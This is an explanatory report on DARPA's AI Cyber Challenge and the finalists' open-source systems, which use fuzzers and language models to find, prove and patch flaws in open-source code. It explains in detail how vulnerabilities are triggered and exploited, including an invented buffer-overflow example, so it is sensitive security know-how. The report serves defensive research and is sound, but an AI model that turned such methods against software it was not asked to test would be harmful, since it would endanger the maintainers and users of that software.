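# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the open-source systems that find and repair software flaws

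## The contest, its aims and the terms needed to follow it

The Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find flaws in other software, prove they are real and write repairs without human help. The systems worked on open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and change. They used large language models (LLMs), AI models such as Claude or GPT that can read and write program code. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and the rules required all seven to publish their systems.

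Anyone can therefore download such a system for free. It is unclear whether these tools can protect a volunteer programmer, a rural hospital or a small country nearly as well as the most capable AI companies can protect themselves.

### Why hospitals and utilities depend on volunteers' code

Hardly any organization writes all of its own software. DARPA (2023), citing the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, put open-source code in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones and cars to electrical grids and factories. One small database engine, SQLite3, runs in billions of devices and applications, according to DARPA (2025). Hospitals are exposed twice over, through their own computers and through the water, power and transport they need to stay open. ARPA-H, in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, reports a 300%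 rise over a decade in ransomware attacks on US health care, in which criminals lock an organization's data and demand money. Some of the hospitals hit had to send patients elsewhere, and some closed for good. (ARPA-H is the US government's research agency for health.)

A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which changes enter it. In a survey by the company Tidelift, described in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers were unpaid hobbyists. Their workload is growing. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, collected 31,267 reports of security flaws from 2017 to January 2025 and found that reports grew by 98% a year while the number of packages grew by 25%. The average time a flaw survived rose by 85% over the period. More people searching for flaws will produce more reports even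 if the code gets no worse, and will also find older flaws, which raises the average. In NPM, the main collection of JavaScript packages, 49% of the reports concerned packages that were deliberately malicious, which repair tools can't fix. Maintainers still need time to deal with a report, whatever the reason for it.

Few people have the skill to find flaws, and repairing one requires knowledge of the particular program. Someone has to reproduce the problem, trace its cause, change the code without breaking anything users rely on, and release a new version. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws offer from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars per report, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Volunteer projects can seldom pay such sums.

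### One flaw, from harness to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. One of the oldest kinds is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. In an invented example, an open-source library written in C opens medical images. Each image file contains a comment, and just before it a number that gives the comment's length. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the comment, but the code copies in the full length given in the file. If that length is 300 bytes, the program writes 236 bytes past the end of the space, and C does nothing to stop it. The extra bytes overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the comment in memory. If that includes the address of the code to run next, an attacker who picks the bytes carefully can take over the program.

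A careful reader might spot the mistake, but a large library has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Fuzzing is a brute-force alternative that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it. The tool that does this, a fuzzer, produces only bytes, so it can test only the code that a harness reaches. A harness is a small program that a programmer writes to pass the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software under test, in this case the function that reads comments.

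Google's free OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. The 2025 final used OSS-Fuzz's format for packaging a project with its harnesses, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by organizers, competitors and outside researchers. Five of the final's 53 challenges had no harness, and the organizers did not score them.

Suppose the fuzzer produces a file in which the number is 66. The library writes two bytes too many, quite possibly with no visible effect. A sanitizer is a set of checks, compiled into a program, that stop it and report when it does something unsafe. Here it halts the library at the bad write and reports the type of error, the line of code and the chain of function calls that led there. The file is now a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that shows the flaw is real by making the program crash or misbehave. A maintainer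 can run it and see the result in seconds, which isn't possible with a message claiming that some line looks dangerous.

The remaining step is the patch, a change to source code meant to remove a flaw and keep the program working. The obvious patch here is a single line that rejects any comment longer than 64 bytes. The PoV then no longer causes an error, the library still compiles, and the project's own tests pass because all the test images have short comments. But if the image format allows comments of up to 256 bytes, the patch rejects valid files, and some older scans will not open. Or if the thumbnail function contains the same careless copy, the patch leaves that flaw in place. In either case, the patch is semantically incorrect, meaning that it passes every automatic check but leaves the flaw partly in place or changes the program's intended behavior. A correct patch would set aside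 256 bytes and reject anything longer, in both functions.

If the library were real, the flaw would be a zero-day, a real flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. People who find one usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing anything. A contest also needs flaws whose location the judges know in advance. The AIxCC organizers therefore relied mostly on synthetic vulnerabilities, which they planted in a copy of real software and kept out of the public version. Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers wrote most of the final's planted flaws by hand, drawing on old, known flaws without copying them, since the originals might have been in an LLM's training data.

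### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the 2025 final

DARPA had tried automatic repair once before. Its Cyber Grand Challenge began in 2014 and ended in Las Vegas in August 2016, when seven systems spent eleven hours attacking and repairing programs without human help. The programs were binaries, meaning compiled machine code without the readable source, and they ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that allowed only a handful of basic operations. This restricted setting made the problem tractable, but it also made the results less directly applicable to the software that hospitals run. LLM-based methods did not yet exist. ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won $2 million. Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third and returned for the new contest.

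DARPA announced AIxCC on August 9, 2023, at the Black Hat security conference. This time the targets were real open-source projects in C and Java, with their source code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to lend technology and expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, advised on making the challenges realistic. ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to reward top performers and help move the results into medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment (DARPA, 2024). For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per team.

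Forty-two teams entered, according to Zhang and colleagues. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where DARPA (2024) reported testing "nearly 40" systems on altered versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Apache Tika. Together, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and four in Java. They also found one real bug in SQLite3. DARPA later gave the semifinal rates as 37% found and 25% patched, which implies about 60 planted flaws. These figures count a flaw as found if any system found it, and no single system did this well.

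The semifinal's design also penalized systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery, because a team had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against the PoVs of all the teams.

Seven teams went through, and each won $2 million. A year later their systems together found 54 of the final's 63 planted flaws and patched 43. In order of final score, the finalists were:

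| Team | System | Background | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | New York security company | $3 million |
| Theori | RoboDuck | AI researchers and security professionals in the US and South Korea | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Academic | None |
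| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Academic | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Academic | None |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Industry | None |

Published totals for the prize money differ, but $29.5 million is the safest figure for the contest itself. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) give that total, made up of $7 million for seven small businesses that submitted winning design papers before the semifinal, $14 million for the seven finalists and $8.5 million for the top three in the final. Lower totals date from the 2023 announcement, when DARPA planned on at most five finalists. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) gives $18.5 million, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) gives "almost $20 million".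 *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste, a staff member of the nonprofit that coordinated disclosure of the real flaws found in the contest, gives $30.5 million without a breakdown. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million at the final, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *#DEFCON*, but that brings the total to $30.9 million, not $30.5 million.

The requirement that teams publish their systems matters more to outsiders than the prizes do. To accept semifinal money and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release both its semifinal and final systems under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which decides which licenses count as open source. Teams had until two weeks after the final, and DARPA reserved the right to publish the systems of any team that missed the deadline. Four teams released theirs on the day the result was announced.

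The rule had two exemptions: intellectual property that a team owned before the contest began, and outside commercial products that its system relied on. The LLMs fall under the second exemption, so a download contains the code that directs the models but not the commercial models themselves. Anyone who wants to run the system has to buy access to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or adapt the system to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

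### Weaker defenders, capability leaders and three gaps

A weaker defender is an organization or person that must protect software without the strongest AI models, much money or specialist staff. Sabin (2025), in *Axios Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, names water systems, rural hospitals and local governments. Volunteer maintainers and small states also fit this definition. A capability leader is an actor with the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and the computing power to use them at scale. OpenAI is one, and its *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run that validated and generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel at a cost of $1.2 million in model use.

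A weaker defender can fall behind a leader in finding flaws, repairing them correctly, or getting the repairs installed. Each gap needs separate evidence because a tool may close one without affecting the others.

In finding flaws, a public system would come "close to a leader's defense" if it found most of the serious flaws that a leader's system finds in the same code, not much later and for a sum that a weaker defender could raise. A high score on planted flaws is encouraging but cannot show this without a leader's score on the same flaws. The budget matters as much as the score, because a volunteer cannot spend $1.2 million on a run, however good the free software around the model is.

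The standard for repair has to be stricter than whether a PoV still crashes the program. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, count a patch as successful only if it closes every known way to exploit the flaw and makes no erroneous change to the program's behavior. By that measure, two leading commercial models had a low success rate on six difficult real flaws. Weaker defenders might therefore come close to the leaders simply because everyone's automatic patches are poor, which would not be reassuring. A fairer comparison includes the engineers a leader can assign to check its models' patches. A weaker defender would be close to a leader if the patches it accepted, after whatever review it could manage, were correct about as often.

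A CRS has little control over whether its patches are installed. After a maintainer accepts the patch to the invented image library, the company that makes the image viewer has to adopt the new version, test it and ship it, and the hospital is no safer until it installs the update. At the press briefing after the final, Jennifer Roberts, an ARPA-H official, said that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Many flaws in other sectors also go unpatched. The telecommunications company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025, and CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in a US government catalog of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that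 AI has helped attackers cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, and that 31% of breaches now begin with a software flaw, more than begin with stolen passwords and other credentials.

Closeness in installation would mean that the hospital runs the repaired version about as soon as a leader would on its own machines, and before a working attack is in circulation. DARPA and ARPA-H added the $1.4 million with adoption in mind, and Sabin reports that teams receive it in stages as they show that infrastructure organizations are using their tools. But this rewards use of the tools rather than installation of the repairs, so a hospital's supplier could run a tool every night while the scanners on the wards stay on last year's software.

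## How the systems find flaws and prove them

The finalists' systems produced PoVs in two ways. In the first, an LLM prepares better inputs for a fuzzer, which then searches for flaws. In the second, an LLM reads the code, picks out a suspicious line and writes an input meant to trigger the flaw there. Zhang and colleagues, who read the code of all seven systems, found that five used both methods, while BugBuster and Lacrosse got their PoVs from fuzzing alone.

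Either way, the system runs the input through the harness and counts it as a PoV only if the program crashes, hangs or triggers a sanitizer. If an LLM flags a harmless line, the system therefore wastes money but does not produce a false PoV. The systems also cannot prove flaws that cause none of these failures, which may include a missing permission check that lets one hospital employee read another's files.

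### Where fuzzing gets stuck

A modern fuzzer starts from sample inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random. It measures coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input runs. It keeps any input that runs new code and makes further changes to it. The fuzzer can get deeper into a program this way, branch by branch, as long as each step produces measurable progress.

Suppose the invented image library opens a comment only if the file carries the right six-letter tag. The code moves each letter of the tag one place forward in the alphabet and compares the whole result with WINTER, so only VHMSDQ passes. Six bytes have 256⁶, or about 281 trillion, possible values. A fuzzer that fills them at random, at 10,000 inputs a second, would need about 890 years on average to find the tag. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives 12 hours as the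 final's limit for searching a whole codebase. In that time, one fuzzer would have about a 1 in 650,000 chance of finding the tag, and a thousand fuzzers together would have about a 1 in 650 chance.

Coverage doesn't help here, because the program runs the same code for a tag with five correct letters as for one with none. Some fuzzers copy words from the program's comparisons into their inputs, but this fails too, because the program changes WINTER to XJOUFS before comparing it. Anyone who reads the code can move each letter of WINTER back by one and pass on the first try.

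Many of the final's planted flaws sat behind barriers of this kind, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some required a valid spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form. A random change usually breaks such a format, so the program rejects the file before reaching the flaw. Compression and other encodings cause similar trouble because changing one byte can garble the decoded data. Other flaws required an input that matched a text pattern or satisfied an arithmetic condition.

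Early in the contest, Google's engineers tried a sample challenge in the Linux kernel and found that even hours of fuzzing would not easily expose the flaw unless they supplied seeds close to an input that triggered it. They suggested asking an LLM to write the seeds, or a script to generate them, from the harness's source code, and most of the finalists did so.

### Better inputs for the fuzzer

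Good seeds need not come from an LLM. Five teams collected sample files before the final and matched them to harnesses. lkmidas, in *Two-year Recap*, an insider's account of BugBuster, describes a store of files that had triggered known flaws in the past, sorted by file type. For an unfamiliar project, a small LLM agent looked at where data entered the program and chose the types to use. (An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step.)

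Every team except FuzzingBrain's also had an LLM write new seeds. The LLM usually wrote a short Python program to generate the file rather than writing the file directly, which makes the fiddly parts easier to get right. In one run described in Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), an agent that needed a zip file called Python's zip library instead of assembling the file byte by byte.

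A grammar goes further by describing the parts of a valid input and their order, so that the fuzzer can vary the contents without breaking the structure. Even a crude grammar that limits the tag in the toy example to six capital letters reduces the possibilities to 26⁶, or about 309 million. The same fuzzer then needs 8.6 hours on average instead of 890 years.

Artiphishell had an LLM component called Grammar Guy for this work. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a rival's account of the seven designs based on interviews before the results, describes it as revising its grammars according to which code the fuzzer had not yet run. Grammar Guy used a sizable share of the team's LLM budget. The contest may have made the technique look more useful than it is on real software. According to lkmidas, some flaws in the practice rounds triggered only if the input contained a particular string, such as "verysimpleprotocol",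 and real flaws seldom depend on such a string.

Four systems also used LLMs to get past branches that had stopped the fuzzer. RoboDuck's agent, for example, used coverage data to find large sections of code that no input had reached, then wrote inputs aimed at them. Theori (2025) reports that the agent often reached new code even when the existing seeds had stopped making progress. This lets the fuzzer test more code, though that code may not contain any flaws.

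Concolic execution, an older technique, can also solve the toy check. It records the calculations that a program performs on its input and solves them backwards, like an equation. Atlantis was the only finalist to use it. Team Atlanta found that even the best existing tools needed substantial engineering before they could handle large real programs. An LLM can often do the same job without specially preparing the program, which may be its main advantage for a small team.

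### From a suspicious line to a crash

Theori has published the fullest account of the direct route. Its system, RoboDuck, begins by making a long list of suspected flaws. Some come from Infer, a conventional static analyzer, which examines code without running it. Others come from LLMs, which read either one function at a time or several related files together. Most of the suspected flaws are not real. In RoboDuck's setup, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false.

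The system then filters the list in two stages. An LLM rates each report as likely or unlikely to be real, and RoboDuck scores the report by the probability the model assigns to each answer. This costs about $0.001 per report. An agent that can browse the source code then examines only the top 20%, at about $0.50 each, within a spending limit. For 10,000 reports, the two stages would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined every report. However, the filter also discards real flaws that receive low scores. lkmidas understood from the team's interview that roughly half of the reports that passed both stages were false.

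Next the system needs an input that reaches the suspect line. A separate agent analyzes the harness and writes an "input encoder", a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the bytes the harness expects. RoboDuck tests the encoder separately and reuses it for every suspected flaw reached through that harness, so the agent that writes the PoV can work on triggering the flaw.

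That agent questions two helper agents instead of reading the source code directly, according to Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025). One helper answers from the source code, and the other uses a debugger to see what the program does as it runs. This keeps long listings out of the main agent's limited working context. If several attempts fail, the system tells the agent to form three hypotheses about the failure and test each with the debugger. Three copies of the agent, running on different LLMs, work on the same suspected flaw, and when one succeeds, the others stop. Like RoboDuck, Atlantis and Artiphishell separate the task of reaching the line from the task of triggering the flaw.

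Theori's best example is an unplanted flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely. Fuzzing never exposed it, despite many test runs on many cores for many hours. Infer flagged the line, and the agent built an input that failed early because it lacked a required identifier. The debugging helper found the omission, and after 40 minutes and about $4.25 in LLM fees the agent had a working PoV. The developers had already fixed the flaw, but only after the LLM's training cutoff.

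The $4.25 is the cost of one successful attempt, not the average cost of finding a flaw. RoboDuck had spotted the same flaw in several test runs but rarely triggered it. Theori also chose which runs to describe. A complete set of attempts on the document reader Apache Tika included false reports and targets that may have been impossible. Each project cost hundreds of dollars.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simpler approach FuzzingBrain took. For a code change, its basic strategy gives an LLM the change and the harness and asks for a Python script that creates an input to crash the program. If the input doesn't cause a crash, the system gives the LLM the program's output and a summary of the code that ran, and the LLM tries again. After five failures, the system switches to another of its five models. More elaborate strategies request five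 inputs at a time, suggest particular classes of flaw, or supply the chains of function calls that lead to the suspect code.

In one practice round, the team used up its OpenAI credits. Much of the money went on LLM work that could not have succeeded, because the harnesses could not reach the flaw. For the final, the team limited each machine to 60 minutes of LLM work.

An AI audit that reads code without running it can miss a flaw spread over a complicated sequence of execution steps. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* illustrates this with a contest flaw in Little CMS, a color-management library. LLMs can also fail at long calculations. Zhang and colleagues describe two flaws planted in the data-transfer tool curl that required several encryption or scrambling steps in a row. No system found them, probably because small LLM errors added up from step to step.

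### How each route feeds the other

An LLM's failed attempt to trigger a crash is often an excellent seed for a fuzzer. Suppose the LLM works out the tag VHMSDQ in the toy example but gives the comment a length of 60, which fits within the allotted 64 bytes, so nothing crashes. A fuzzer that starts from this file can change 60 to 66 within moments, but without the file it would probably never have passed the tag check.

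Five systems passed LLM-written inputs to their fuzzers in this way. FuzzingBrain put them in a shared folder and deleted any older than ten minutes to stop the folder from growing too large. Theori sometimes saw RoboDuck's fuzzer crash the target before an agent did, using the agent's own failed attempts.

In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, the fuzzers also gave the LLMs coverage data and inputs that reached a suspect line without triggering the flaw. An agent could then work on triggering the flaw without first having to find a path to the line.

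It is hard to say how much each route contributes. In FuzzingBrain's practice rounds, LLM strategies found nearly all the PoVs and the fuzzer found one or two. But the team had deliberately kept its fuzzing minimal, and Sheng and colleagues think they probably missed flaws by not adding other fuzzers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an LLM compares with a well-tuned fuzzing setup.

### Seven bets on how to combine them

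The systems differ mainly in how much they leave to the LLM. The table follows Zhang and colleagues' study of the submitted code.

| System | Main bet | LLM writes fuzzer seeds | LLM lists suspect code | LLM writes PoVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Many independent methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buttercup | Fixed workflows with mid-tier models | Yes | No | Yes |
| RoboDuck | Agents built around bug candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
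| FuzzingBrain | Many LLM strategies in a simple framework | No, but reuses failed PoVs | Yes | Yes |
| Artiphishell | Broad technical coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BugBuster | Mostly classic fuzzing | Yes | No | No |
| Lacrosse | Several LLMs in one workflow | Yes | Yes, for patches only | No |

Team Atlanta built Atlantis as a group of separate systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the rest. Three of them looked for flaws. Atlantis-C recompiled programs to make its fuzzers more effective, a powerful method that could break. Atlantis-Java looked for dangerous uses of particular Java functions. Atlantis-Multilang avoided risky changes to the build and used LLMs more heavily. According to Kim and colleagues, Multilang supplied 84 of the 118 Atlantis PoVs that passed the contest's verification during the final, despite its more cautious builds.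 The logs are incomplete, however, and some of these PoVs may have been duplicates. The specialized systems also added PoVs of their own.

Trail of Bits broke Buttercup's work into small, fixed steps and used an LLM only where ordinary tools fell short. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because they expected a mid-tier model to be enough for a well-defined step. Buttercup's PoV agent chooses what to attack without a list of suspected flaws prepared in advance.

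Theori made the opposite choice and built RoboDuck around the list of bug candidates, which is central to everything from producing PoVs to judging outside reports. Fuzzing is a backup. One reason for this design was that the system should improve whenever the underlying models do, with no extra work by the team. A system built around fuzzing has less to gain from a better model because the LLM does less of the work.

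FuzzingBrain consists of a simple framework and 23 strategies, each a separate Python script. Ten generate PoVs and the other 13 generate patches. LLMs helped write more than 90% of the system's code, which let a small team build it quickly. But Sheng and colleagues found it much harder to debug code they had not written themselves, and anyone who maintains the published version will have the same problem.

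Shellphish built Artiphishell from 53 components and wrote its own platform to start them and pass data between them. Artiphishell was the only system in which an LLM added markers to the program under test to give the fuzzer extra signs of progress. In the toy example, such a marker could show how many letters of the tag were correct, so the fuzzer could find them one at a time.

BugBuster's team chose simple, familiar methods for the final because it wanted a reliable system. In the semifinal, lkmidas recalls, build errors had kept its system from scoring on one or two projects. The system for the final ran three kinds of fuzzer and used LLMs to write seeds but not PoVs. Team members had doubted that an LLM-first system could work, and lkmidas later wrote that they had been "proven very wrong".

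Lacrosse's team updated a system that was almost ten years old. A central program assigned tasks, and several LLMs ran in parallel or replaced one another when one failed. Trail of Bits understood from the interviews that Lacrosse ran 300 to 500 fuzzing agents. According to lkmidas, the worker machines all ran the same code and communicated only with the central one. This made the system simpler to connect but dependent on a single machine.

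The final's scores don't show which approach was best, because crashes and submission tactics also affected them. Nobody has yet moved all the techniques onto one platform and tested them with equal resources.

### Whole programs and single changes

The final had two kinds of search. A full scan covers the whole codebase, as a project might do before a new release. A delta scan covers one change to the code, as a maintainer might do before accepting a contribution. Systems had 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan.

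In a full scan, the system must first decide where to look. FuzzingBrain, for instance, identifies the functions a harness can reach, which typically cuts thousands of candidates to a manageable number, and has LLMs rank them by how likely they are to contain a flaw. A delta scan starts with a much shorter list, since the changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. RoboDuck gives the change to two agents, one of which sees a version without the parts that probably don't matter. Each agent must state the conditions that would trigger a suspected flaw, mainly to make the LLM consider whether an input can reach the flaw at all, which reduces false reports.

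Old flaws did not count in a delta scan, so Atlantis also ran each PoV on the previous version of the program and discarded the PoV if that version crashed too. BugBuster traced the paths from the harness to the changed functions and steered its fuzzers along them.

LLMs seem to help most with delta scans. Zhang and colleagues counted 22 planted flaws that the systems found and plain fuzzing missed, and 15 of them were in code changes. Atlantis and BugBuster steered their fuzzers toward the changed code but found no flaws there that the other systems all missed, so LLMs probably explain why the systems found more than plain fuzzing did.

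This is encouraging for volunteer projects, which could check a few hundred lines at a time instead of paying to search everything. But FuzzingBrain's instructions told the LLM that the change contained a flaw, as most changes in the final did. Most changes in real projects don't, so a maintainer who used the same settings would often pay for a full series of attempts to break harmless code. Delta scans also don't look for flaws that were already in the program.

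### One flaw, thousands of crashes

A fuzzer can crash a program thousands of times through a single flaw, so each system has to decide which crashes come from the same flaw. The usual method is to compare the type of error, the place where the program stopped and the chain of function calls that led there. Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster relied on such rules. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain also used LLMs. FuzzingBrain gave pairs of crash reports to three models and treated a pair as duplicates if at least two models judged them to be.

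If the rules for merging duplicate reports are too loose, systems lose real flaws. The network tool shadowsocks-libev contained five planted overflows in one function, distinguishable only by line number, and several systems merged them. Hangs are even harder to tell apart because different infinite loops leave nearly identical traces. In the PDF library PDFBox, one easily triggered hang also kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach flaws deeper in the code.

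If the rules for identifying duplicates are too strict, duplicates pile up. Lacrosse compared only fingerprints of the input files, so it counted any two different files as different discoveries. It produced more than 1,200 PoVs for one planted flaw.

BugBuster's team tried both call-chain matching and an LLM, but each merged unrelated flaws. The team went back to strict rules and checked for duplicates again after patching. If the patch for each of two groups of crashes also stopped the crashes in the other, the system treated the two groups as one flaw.

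The contest did not count duplicate PoVs against a team's accuracy, so every team submitted new PoVs as soon as it could. A volunteer maintainer would have to read each report and would probably want stricter filtering than the finalists used.

### Judging a static analyzer's report

Many projects already use static analyzers, whose warnings are often false. During the final, the organizers sent the systems 13 such warnings in SARIF, a standard format that gives the location and type of a suspected flaw. Eight were valid and five were not, and the systems had to tell them apart.

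Atlantis and Buttercup called a report correct only if it matched a PoV they had already found. This cautious rule meant they could never call a report false. Buttercup judged just one report. Atlantis judged eight and wrongly matched PoVs to two of the invalid ones. RoboDuck compared reports with its list of candidates, rejected those without a match and changed its answer if new evidence appeared.

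Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse asked LLMs to judge the reports. BugBuster first checked whether it had already found the flaw and whether the code was reachable. BugBuster judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly, and Artiphishell nine. Calling every report valid would have been right eight times, and with only 13 reports the difference could easily be luck.

FuzzingBrain asked three LLMs to judge each report and took the majority verdict, but it submitted the verdict only when they found the report correct. It also tried to write a PoV for any report that seemed valid or remained in doubt. A successful PoV may be more useful to a maintainer than the verdict, because it proves that the reported flaw is real.

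A rejected report may still describe a real flaw. Kim and colleagues explain that, under the contest's rules, a correct report had to describe a crash that a harness could reach and a sanitizer would detect. A warning about a real flaw in code without a harness would therefore count as incorrect, and a maintainer who dismissed it for that reason would leave the flaw in place.

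## How the systems write and check patches

All seven finalists repaired flaws with much the same loop. The system works out why the PoV crashes the program, has an LLM change the code, rebuilds the program and runs the PoV again. If nothing crashes, most systems run the project's own tests. If any step fails, the system sends the failure back to the LLM, which tries again. When a patch passes, the system checks whether it duplicates an earlier one and then submits it.

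Researchers call a patch that passes these checks "plausible". A plausible patch can still be semantically incorrect, and many of the finalists' patches were.

### What the LLM has to work with

A patching system starts with the program's full source code, a PoV, the harness and a script that runs the project's tests, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). In a delta scan, it also has the code change that introduced the flaw. The script shows whether a patch passes the tests, but not what the program should do.

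The network analyzer Wireshark, one of the final's targets, has 4.9 million lines of code, too many for an LLM to read at once. Zhang and colleagues found that every team gave the LLM the sanitizer's crash report and the results of its failed attempts, and let it search the code for anything else it needed. Five teams built an index so that the LLM could look up a function by name. Four supplied information from the running program, such as the values a debugger showed at the crash, and three included the bytes of the PoV.

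A patch can fail when the tool writing it lacks context. Kim, Han and colleagues describe how Aider, an open-source coding tool, wrote a patch for a flaw in the web server Nginx during the semifinal without looking up two definitions it needed. Team Atlanta trained its own model to find such context.

Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell had a separate step for finding the root cause, because a program often crashes far from the mistake. In this step, Buttercup could compare up to 15 PoVs and RoboDuck up to three. In the invented image library, one PoV might crash the comment reader and another the thumbnail function. Comparing the two would suggest that the careless copy occurs in both places, which neither PoV would show alone.

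Hangs are harder to trace because a Java program stuck in a loop typically leaves no record of where it was. Atlantis reran the program and recorded its chain of function calls 30 times. The functions that keep appearing probably contain the loop.

Even a precise crash report can mislead the LLM. Another Nginx flaw involves the "Prefer" header, which should appear only once per request. Nginx stores the first header in memory. When a second arrives, it frees that memory but keeps the address, and when a third arrives, it frees the same memory again, which can corrupt the program. Team Atlanta's LLMs kept proposing to clear the saved address after the memory is first freed. This fixes the error the sanitizer reported, but Nginx still doesn't reject the invalid request. The intended patch also ends the request with a "bad request" error and reports the failure to the calling code.

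Team Atlanta built a patcher called Vincent for such cases. Before changing any code, Vincent has the LLM list rules that the program seems to follow, which makes the LLM consider more than the crash. For Nginx, one rule was that the server must either reject a request with an invalid header or log the problem and continue, although the second option would still let the bad request through.

### Changing the code and trying again

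The contest required each patch to be a diff, a strictly formatted list of lines to remove and add. LLMs make formatting mistakes, so several systems used ordinary software to produce the diff. FuzzingBrain, for example, asks the LLM for a complete new version of the faulty function, swaps it in, and uses the version-control tool Git to generate the diff.

The system then tests the patch and returns any compiler error, crash report or failed test to the LLM. MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's patchers, allows ten evaluations, including the first run that reproduces the crash. FuzzingBrain switches models after repeated failures, as it does when writing PoVs. In Buttercup, a separate agent analyzes each failure and guides the other agents.

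Most of the time spent waiting for a patch goes to LLM calls and rebuilding the program, which can take minutes per attempt. FuzzingBrain compensated by running 20 to 30 patching processes at once on a single machine for one flaw. Atlantis and Artiphishell saved and reused compiled pieces of the program. In a test of 110 C projects, this worked for 107 and cut total build time by about 55%. This doesn't always save enough time. In the final, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and the build for one Wireshark flaw took most of that.

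### Many patchers, a divided job or one patcher with many settings

Atlantis ran eight patchers, six written by the team and two open-source tools, Aider and SWE-Agent. The patchers used different LLMs and methods, so one might fix a flaw that another could not. Artiphishell paired an agent that could explore the code freely with a much simpler patcher, which analyzed the program with conventional tools and then asked an LLM for a patch in one step. Atlantis stopped at the first plausible patch, while Artiphishell kept and ranked all of them.

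Buttercup and RoboDuck each divide patching among several agents. In Buttercup, one agent finds the root cause, the next chooses a repair strategy and a third writes the patch. The advisory agent steps in after failures. RoboDuck's main agent writes the patch and calls a second agent for information about the code. Dividing the work keeps each agent's instructions short, but a wrong diagnosis at the start can mislead every later agent.

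FuzzingBrain, BugBuster and Lacrosse each used a single agent design and varied its settings. FuzzingBrain's patching strategies differed mainly in which functions they showed the LLM and what advice they included. BugBuster tried 16 combinations of prompt contents and "temperature", a setting that controls how random an LLM's answers are. Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to expensive ones only if the cheap ones failed. Lacrosse's approach seems the easiest for a volunteer project to afford.

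### PatchIsland and the value of variety

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min et al., 2026) describes and tests the patching part of Atlantis. Running every patcher at once is fast but expensive. If the system then accepts the first plausible patch, it tends to pick bad patches, because some patchers quickly produce plausible ones by deleting a function or making it return early.

PatchIsland runs several queues of patchers in parallel. Within each queue, the patchers most likely to produce correct patches go first, and the others run only if those fail. Patchers that depend on the same AI company's models share a queue where possible, so that they don't all hit that company's usage limit at once. The patcher first in the order produced 91% of the successful patches in the team's test.

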